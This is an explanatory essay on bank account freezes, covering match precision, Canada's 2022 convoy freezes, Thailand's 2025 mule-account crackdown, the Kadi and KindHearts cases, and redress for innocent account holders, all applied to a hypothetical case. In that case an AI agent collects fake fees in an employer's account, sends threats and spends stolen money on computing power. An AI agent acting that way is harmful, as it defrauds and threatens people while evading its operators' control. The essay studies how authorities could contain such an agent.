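Suppose a thief uses ChatGPT agent in five stolen accounts at Mara's bank, and 4,000 other customers use it honestly. A search for the agent's fingerprint flags all 4,005 accounts, so its precision is about 0.1%. The bank then checks which of them paid a new payee within ten minutes of a password change. If all five stolen accounts and 20 of the honest ones did, 25 accounts remain and precision rises to 20%.

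The password check helps because, like a birth date in name matching, it adds information that the first match didn't contain. But a thief can avoid the check by waiting an hour before making a payment, whereas a person on a sanctions list can't change when they were born.

The most useful check depends on what matched:

| What matched | Innocent explanation | A check that could help |
|---|---|---|
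| Browser fingerprint | The customers use the same agent or the same kind of device | Ask each customer to confirm recent payments |
| Payment card | A family shares the card, or someone stole it | Ask the card's owner which purchases were theirs |
| Network address | The customers share an office or use the same app | Compare the payees and the times of the payments |
| Pattern of payments | The account belongs to a landlord or a club treasurer | Ask a few of the payers what they were paying for |

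Card numbers have no alternative spellings, so a search for one should return few accidental matches, but a match still proves only that two accounts used the same card.

Furst recommends looking for groups of accounts that share details such as an email address, phone number or payee. He argues that one odd account might mean little, but fifty linked accounts behaving in the same suspicious way should make a bank extremely confident. This is reasonable unless the links have an innocent cause, such as fifty students in one hall of residence all paying their rent on the first of the month. The bank should count how many ordinary groups of customers look the same before treating a group's size as evidence.

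A bank that finds a possible match also has to decide whom to tell. If it warns other banks that Mara's account is linked to a harmful agent, they may refuse to deal with her, as the car dealer did with Ramirez. Calling the link "potential" does little to protect her, because the other banks may not have the time or the records to check it. Before warning them, the bank should compare everything it knows about her with the evidence about the agent, including the details that don't fit.

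## Account freezes that caught the wrong people: Canada in 2022 and Thailand in 2025

In February 2022, Canadian police sent banks a list of names, and the banks froze those people's accounts without a court order. In September 2025, Thai banks traced stolen money from account to account and blocked funds belonging to shopkeepers who had received some of it. Neither case involved an AI agent, but authorities would face the same choices if they had only hours to stop a harmful agent from spending money held in dozens of accounts.

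### How names went from the police to the banks

For about three weeks in early 2022, protesters against COVID-19 rules filled the streets around Canada's Parliament with trucks, and others blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, which had never been used since it replaced the War Measures Act in 1988 (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*).

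The next day the government issued the Emergency Economic Measures Order, which required financial companies to stop dealing with any "designated person". A designated person was anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in an assembly likely to lead to a breach of the peace. The accompanying regulations also banned giving property to help such an assembly, so in principle even a donor could count as a designated person.

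A name usually led to a frozen account in four steps:

1. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, collected names from its own investigations and from the Ottawa and Ontario police.
2. It sent the names to financial companies. The banks asked whether to treat these people as designated persons, and the RCMP said yes.
3. Each bank compared the names with its customers and froze the accounts if there was a clear match.
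4. The bank told the RCMP or the intelligence service what property it had found.

Angelina Mason, general counsel of the Canadian Bankers Association, described the confirmation and matching to a parliamentary committee (transcript on openparliament.ca). No judge took part at any stage.

The RCMP's *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022) explains that the list it gave banks contained "influencers" in the Ottawa protest and the owners or drivers of vehicles who did not want to leave. The RCMP said it never gave banks a list of donors. According to The Logic, the RCMP also sent crypto-trading platforms a list of wallet addresses they were not allowed to deal with.

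Banks also had to look for designated persons themselves. Mason said in another session that banks relied mainly on the RCMP's names and did not use leaked donor lists (openparliament.ca). But if a bank's normal monitoring flagged an account in light of events in Ottawa, the bank had to freeze it. Michael Hatch, who represented credit unions, called freezing an account "the nuclear option" and told the committee that the accounts they froze beyond the RCMP's list could be counted on one hand (openparliament.ca).

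The RCMP passed on information about roughly 57 people and organisations, which led to the freezing of about 257 accounts, according to the Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument* (2026). That averages between four and five accounts per name, so one wrong name could have cut somebody off from most of their money. In an answer on openparliament.ca, the finance minister gave a slightly higher count of about 280 financial products, including credit cards and lines of credit, worth C$7.9 million in total. One payment processor owned C$3.8 million of that, and the rest comes to about C$15,000 per product.

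### Joint accounts and the missing way out

Mason told the committee that the freezes had no exceptions giving owners access to their money, according to openparliament.ca. If one holder of a joint account was on the list, the other lost access too. A woman who had stayed at home in Alberta could be left with no money for food because her husband had parked his truck in Ottawa. The official totals count accounts, not people, so they don't show how many co-owners lost access.

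The order also had no procedure for getting off the list. A driver who left Ottawa on 16 February had no official way to tell his bank that he had gone home. On 21 February, six days after the order took effect, the RCMP said it was "now working with the banks to build a process" for the frozen accounts.

The same day, the RCMP told financial companies it no longer believed the people it had named were doing anything the regulations prohibited, and the banks began releasing accounts. The government ended the emergency on 23 February. All powers under the order ended with the emergency, according to the Government of Canada's briefing note *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022). The banks testified to the House of Commons that some accounts stayed frozen because of separate court orders.

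The freezes harmed people who were not on the RCMP's list but shared an account with someone who was. There is little public evidence that the RCMP also confused protesters with strangers who had the same names, a common error in sanctions screening. Such errors were less likely because the list was short and named people the police had been watching.

### The inquiry, the courts and the government's defence

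The Emergencies Act requires a public inquiry after each use. Justice Paul Rouleau, who led this one, concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the law's very high threshold. He called the freezes "highly impactful" but proportionate, because they encouraged protesters to leave without the police having to use force. But he criticised the government for not giving people a clear way to unfreeze their assets once they had stopped taking part.

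The courts disagreed with him about the emergency. In January 2024 Richard Mosley, a Federal Court judge, ruled that no national emergency had justified using the Act. He also found that freezing accounts and sharing financial information both breached section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures. He worried that relatives who had no part in the protests could lose the money they needed for their households. Mosley admitted that he had the benefit of hindsight and might have supported the decision to use the Act if he had been in the room at the time.

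The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6*, published on 16 January 2026, upheld the ruling that the government had acted unlawfully. It took a narrower view of the bank accounts than Mosley had, holding that the temporary freezes did not breach section 8 but the searches behind them did. Banks had to disclose property if they had "reason to believe" it belonged to a designated person, which the court considered a lax standard. They disclosed it without a warrant, a neutral decision-maker, notice to the customer or any way to have the decision reviewed. The court described the whole process as ad hoc and confused.

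On that reasoning, authorities may be able to freeze accounts quickly as long as they find them lawfully. If the police ask every bank to search for a harmful agent's accounts, the search could be easier to challenge than the freeze that follows.

The government argues that both courts second-guessed an urgent decision using information that ministers did not have. It also says standards designed for criminal investigations, such as those for wiretaps, don't suit an order whose main purpose was to end the blockades peacefully and prevent new ones. And it says the measures worked, since the emergency lasted only nine days.

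It is hard to tell how much the freezes contributed to that, because the government used many measures at once. Police in Ottawa arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles, and the border crossing at Coutts, Alberta, reopened on the day the order took effect. The freezes may have persuaded some drivers to leave.

On 22 October 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups. One of the groups, the CCLA, promised in *Emergencies Act Case* (2026) to defend its "historic victory".

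### Thailand: following stolen money into shops

Thai authorities were trying to recover money for victims of online scams. Scammers move stolen money through mule accounts, which are bank accounts they control, often in someone else's name. Under an emergency decree from 2025, banks must temporarily block money from a suspected mule account, including in the accounts of people who received it later.

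In Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025), Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of the Bank of Thailand, explains why the search had to be so wide. Victims take about 20 hours on average to realise what has happened and report it. By then, the scammers have usually moved the money and spent some of it.

In September 2025, the authorities and banks expanded their tracing of these payments, as Daranee acknowledged in Nation Thailand's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025). Banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September. Officials said this was not a significant increase, and the central bank later said the average for the month was 10,000 a week. East & Partners reports that the central bank had "dealt with" 2.8 million mule accounts, but that is not the number suspended that September.

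Over the following weekend, shopkeepers and street vendors complained on social media that they couldn't use their money. People queued at cash machines, and some shops put up signs refusing bank transfers. A durian and seafood vendor quoted by The Phuket News received 70% to 80% of daily sales by transfer and feared that a freeze would prevent them from buying stock. Fear of a freeze therefore cost honest traders money even when their own accounts still worked. The central bank later blamed this fear for unusually large cash withdrawals that month, according to Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026).

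Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many of the 10,000 account holders were innocent. Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reports that officials reviewed more than 100 cases on 14 September and released 11, and that most of the others had a direct link to the money trail. Such a link doesn't prove guilt, since a noodle stall that sold lunch to a scammer would have one too. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact* instead attributes the same figure to limits on verification, citing Daranee.

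A second figure has the same weakness. More than 1,300 people had asked a government hotline to unblock their accounts, but only 300 provided enough information. Officials unblocked the accounts of about 10% of those 300 and said the others behaved like mule accounts. The 10% is the share of complaints that officials accepted under their own criteria, and it leaves out people who never called or couldn't get through the process.

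### How a freeze spreads through four accounts

Suppose a scammer tricks someone into sending 50,000 baht to a mule account. The scammer buys a rice cooker for 6,000 baht. The shop pays its supplier 4,000 baht, and the supplier pays a driver 1,000 baht. Twenty hours later, the victim calls the bank, which follows the money and finds this:

| Account | Balance (baht) | Part traced to the victim (baht) |
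|---|---:|---:|
| Scammer's mule account | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| Shop | 80,000 | 2,000 |
| Supplier | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Driver | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 436,000 | 50,000 |

If the bank freezes all four balances, it blocks 436,000 baht to recover at most 50,000. The three bystanders lose access to 392,000 baht, only 6,000 of which came from the scam. If the bank freezes only the mule account, it saves 88% of the victim's money without harming anyone else.

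The damage can then spread to people who never received any stolen money. While its balance is frozen, the shop can't pay its rent or staff, and the supplier can't pay its other drivers.

The 20-hour delay lets the money reach many more accounts. If each account pays five others, three rounds of payments before the victim calls would reach 155 accounts (5 + 25 + 125). Most of those accounts will belong to people who sold something or earned a wage.

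### Holding only the traced sum

Thai officials said banks were supposed to hold only the suspicious amount and leave the rest of an account usable. According to Kaohoon International, only the police could freeze a whole account, and they needed a warrant. Yet many customers and news reports described frozen accounts. Some banks may have blocked more than the rule allowed, and some customers may have mistaken a partial hold for a full freeze. The reports don't show which was more common.

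In the example, holding only the traced sums cuts the money blocked in the bystanders' accounts from 392,000 baht to 6,000. The supplier would hardly notice, and even the driver could still spend 11,000 of his 12,000 baht.

But the bank has to calculate the traced sums carefully. If it simply held whatever each bystander received, it would hold the shop's 6,000 baht, the supplier's 4,000 and the driver's 1,000. With the 44,000 in the mule account, that comes to 55,000 baht, more than the victim lost, because this method counts some of the money several times as it moves along the trail.

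A hold on the full amount received can also exceed the money left in the account. A street vendor who received 6,000 baht and has spent all but 500 would see a balance of −5,500. This may explain why some customers had negative balances, which MLex's *Thailand's central bank freezes accounts in fraud crackdown* (2025) reports.

The length of the trail depends partly on how the bank traces mixed money. The table assumes that the shop paid its supplier with the scammer's money, but the shop also had 78,000 baht of its own in the account. The scammer's money made up about 7% of the 84,000 baht total, so if the bank treats each payment as a proportional mix, only about 286 baht of the supplier's payment came from the scammer. A bank that ignored traced sums below 1,000 baht would then stop at the shop.

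Better arithmetic also doesn't settle whether it is fair to take the shop's money. The shop gave the scammer a rice cooker worth 6,000 baht, so taking the payment to repay the victim shifts the loss to the shop. Many legal systems let someone keep money they accepted honestly in exchange for goods. A short hold to check whether the sale was genuine is much easier to defend than taking the money.

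### How the Thai rules changed

On 15 September, the central bank and the bankers' association announced that banks would normally unblock an innocent person's account within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. Officials would review complaints at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 7 p.m. Banks would freeze only accounts directly connected to a fraud case, and they would develop a system to release innocent customers' money even if nobody complained.

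Banks also had to text customers about a suspension or notify them in their banking apps. According to Pattaya Mail's *Thailand fast-tracks relief for innocent citizens hit by frozen bank accounts*, the message would state the exact amount on hold. The decree limited each suspension to seven days. If the police or the anti-money-laundering office did not obtain a seizure order by then, the bank had to release the money.

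The hotline asked callers for their name, identity card number, account number and bank, and most callers left something out. The bank that imposed the hold already has most of those details, so it could put a case number in the text message to save customers from supplying them again.

Since then, Thailand has become stricter with people it identifies as owners of mule accounts. It closed more than 351,000 mule accounts between October 2025 and June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). Even if 99% of those closures were correct, about 3,500 would be mistakes.

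Draft criteria from August 2026 would go further. Once the authorities identified someone as the owner of a mule account, every bank would suspend all of that person's accounts, and the person could not open new ones. Banks would also freeze some high-risk accounts before any victim had come forward. Thairath Online's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds via AMLO* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson conceding that the measures might affect innocent people and advising them to call the same hotline.

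The government also wants to refund victims without waiting for a court order. For this process, banks must report the remaining balance and the amount of the damage, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. That should make it easier to hold only the traced sum. But if the authorities refund a victim with money that a shop earned honestly, that mistake would be much harder to reverse than a seven-day hold.

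### A wrong list and a misleading trail

With a list like Canada's, the main risks are that the police name the wrong person, name someone too late, or affect somebody who shares an account with a correctly named person. Better identification helps with the first risk, and quick removal from the list helps with the second. Someone who shares an account needs an exemption, because the bank is right that the named person holds the account.

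The Thai banks knew who owned each shop's account, and the stolen money had passed through it, so checking the owner's birth date would not have helped. The mistake was to treat the payment as a sign of involvement in the scam. To correct it, somebody has to find out why the money arrived, for example by looking at the shop's receipts or noticing that the shop receives 60 similar payments every day.

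The purpose of a freeze also matters. Thailand froze accounts to preserve stolen money, so holding more than the traced sum did little for victims. Canada froze accounts to pressure protesters, and there was no stolen sum to trace.

A harmful AI agent can require something in between. Suppose Mara's agent had collected £40,000 in fake fees in her employer's account, which holds £900,000. Holding the £40,000 protects the victims but leaves the agent with £860,000 to spend on computing power or messages, so the bank should also cancel the agent's access. If the bank can't tell which credential the agent uses, it could block payments to new payees for a few hours while the company identifies it.

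The agent's suppliers are in the same position as the Thai shops. A cloud company that sold the agent computing power has received stolen money, but freezing the company's account could interrupt service for thousands of other customers. Asking the company to stop the agent's machines and preserve the records would do more good.

### Why authorities may freeze first and explain later

If a bank warns a scammer that it will freeze an account, the scammer will empty it first. An AI agent could do so within seconds of reading the warning. This is a good reason to freeze the account before giving notice, and courts that have ruled against freezes have accepted it. They have usually objected to what the authorities did after the freeze.

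In October 2001, a United Nations committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The European Union then froze his money without telling him the evidence. In 2008, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that this had violated his rights to be heard, to an effective court review and to property. The court agreed that officials did not have to warn him before the first freeze, because a freeze only works as a surprise, but it said they had to give him their reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards so that he could challenge them. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could fix the procedure.

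The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept his money frozen. In 2013, the Court of Justice ruled against the EU a second time. Most of the reasons were specific enough for him to answer, but when he denied them, the EU produced no evidence to support them. The court said that judges must check whether at least one reason has a solid factual basis, and that they can examine secret evidence and give the person a summary of it. The UN had removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, 11 years after adding him.

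In a similar US case, the Treasury froze all the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, in February 2006 while investigating whether it supported Hamas. The Treasury told the charity very little about the grounds for suspicion. In 2009, Judge James Carr ruled that the freeze was a seizure under the Constitution, so the government had needed probable cause and a warrant. He also found that the government had denied KindHearts due process by failing to give it adequate notice and a meaningful chance to respond.

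To decide what due process requires, American courts weigh what the owner could lose, how likely a mistake is, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and how much the safeguard would burden the government. Once the money is frozen and can't be moved, explaining the freeze is a small burden, while the owner's losses grow every day. That test strongly supports freezing an account without notice on Saturday, but gives little support for still not explaining the freeze by Wednesday.

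KindHearts is a limited precedent because it is one trial judge's decision and the case later settled. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit reached similar conclusions about a charity in Oregon, although it found that the lack of notice had not changed the outcome. Canada's appeal court, by contrast, did not consider the convoy freezes themselves a breach of section 8. A government could therefore need a warrant to freeze an agent's account in one country but not in another.

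### What redress would do for two firms

Suppose the police freeze the accounts of two firms in Britain while investigating Mara's agent. One is her employer, the broadband company, whose agent did collect the £40,000. The other is a design firm with six employees and £60,000 in the bank. A thief's agent used an API key stolen from the design firm to write some of the threats, and the police mistook the firm for the thief.

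Notice of the hold helps the broadband company most in the first hour. The company may not know its agent is threatening anyone, and a message from the bank could lead it to shut the agent down before the police work out which program to stop. The message should give the amount on hold, who ordered the hold, when it expires and whom to call. If the police suspect that the company's managers ordered the fraud, a short delay in sending the message may be justified, but a judge should have to approve a long one.

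For the design firm, the reasons matter more. It can't respond to an accusation as general as "suspected financial crime". If the police tell it that its API key was used to send threats at 02:14 on Saturday, the firm can check its logs, find requests from an unfamiliar server and report that the key was stolen. The explanation needs enough detail for an innocent firm to see what went wrong, but it doesn't have to reveal how the police obtained their evidence.

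Both firms then need a quick decision on whether the freeze should continue. Thailand's reviews take a few hours, which is fast enough to save a small business, but the officials and banks who run them also run the crackdown. A judge is more independent but slower. It is sensible to have both, with a bank review the same day and a hearing before a judge within about a week. The judge might leave £40,000 of the broadband company's money on hold and release the other £860,000. The design firm should get everything back, unless the police have evidence that it benefited from the thefts.

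Even a week-long freeze can be too long without exemptions. British courts can let the owner of a frozen account withdraw money for reasonable living expenses or to keep a business going, which Canada's order did not allow. The broadband company's bank could pay last month's employees their usual wages directly, which would protect the staff without letting the agent add a fake employee. The design firm also needs its rent and wages paid, or it may close before it can prove its innocence. An exemption for legal fees matters for the same reason, and Judge Carr criticised the Treasury for restricting KindHearts' use of its own money to pay its lawyers.

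When a freeze has an expiry date, the authorities must either present better evidence or release the money. Thailand's seven-day limit protects a business like the design firm even if no one reads its complaint. The broadband company benefits because it knows how long it will need to borrow money. But a freeze may expire while the agent still has access, so the company and its bank should cancel the agent's credentials before the freeze ends.

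After the police clear the design firm, its name may still be on other lists. If they warned eight banks, payment companies and AI providers, and each has a 95% chance of correcting its records properly, the chance that all eight do so is only about 66%. The police should therefore record everyone they warn, send each of them the correction and ask for confirmation. The RCMP's notice of 21 February 2022 at least went to the financial companies that had received the names. Thailand's draft rules make this more important, because one mistaken entry could close a person's accounts everywhere. The broadband company can't ask to have its record wiped, but the record should say that its agent misbehaved and that the company stopped it, so that other banks don't treat the whole company as fraudulent.

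Some losses remain after all these corrections, such as a client who left the design firm over a missed deadline. Canada's Emergencies Act requires the government to pay reasonable compensation for losses caused by measures under the Act, while the economic order protected banks from lawsuits for complying with it. In Britain, a court can award compensation for a mistaken account freeze only in exceptional circumstances, a test that a small firm would struggle to meet if it had lost just two weeks' income.

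Modest compensation for innocent people whose accounts are suspended need not cost much compared with the money at stake, though one argument against generous compensation is that it would make authorities too cautious. Thailand froze 3.6 billion baht in criminal assets in nine months, or about 92 million baht a week. If 1,000 innocent people a week each received 500 baht a day for a three-day suspension, the total would be 1.5 million baht a week, less than 2% of the amount frozen. The state should pay, since a bank that had to pay for every honest mistake might wait too long before acting.

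The design firm would have a strong claim under such a scheme. The broadband company should receive nothing for the hold on the £40,000, which belonged to its victims. But if the police had kept the other £860,000 frozen for a month after learning that it was clean, the company should be able to claim for that month.
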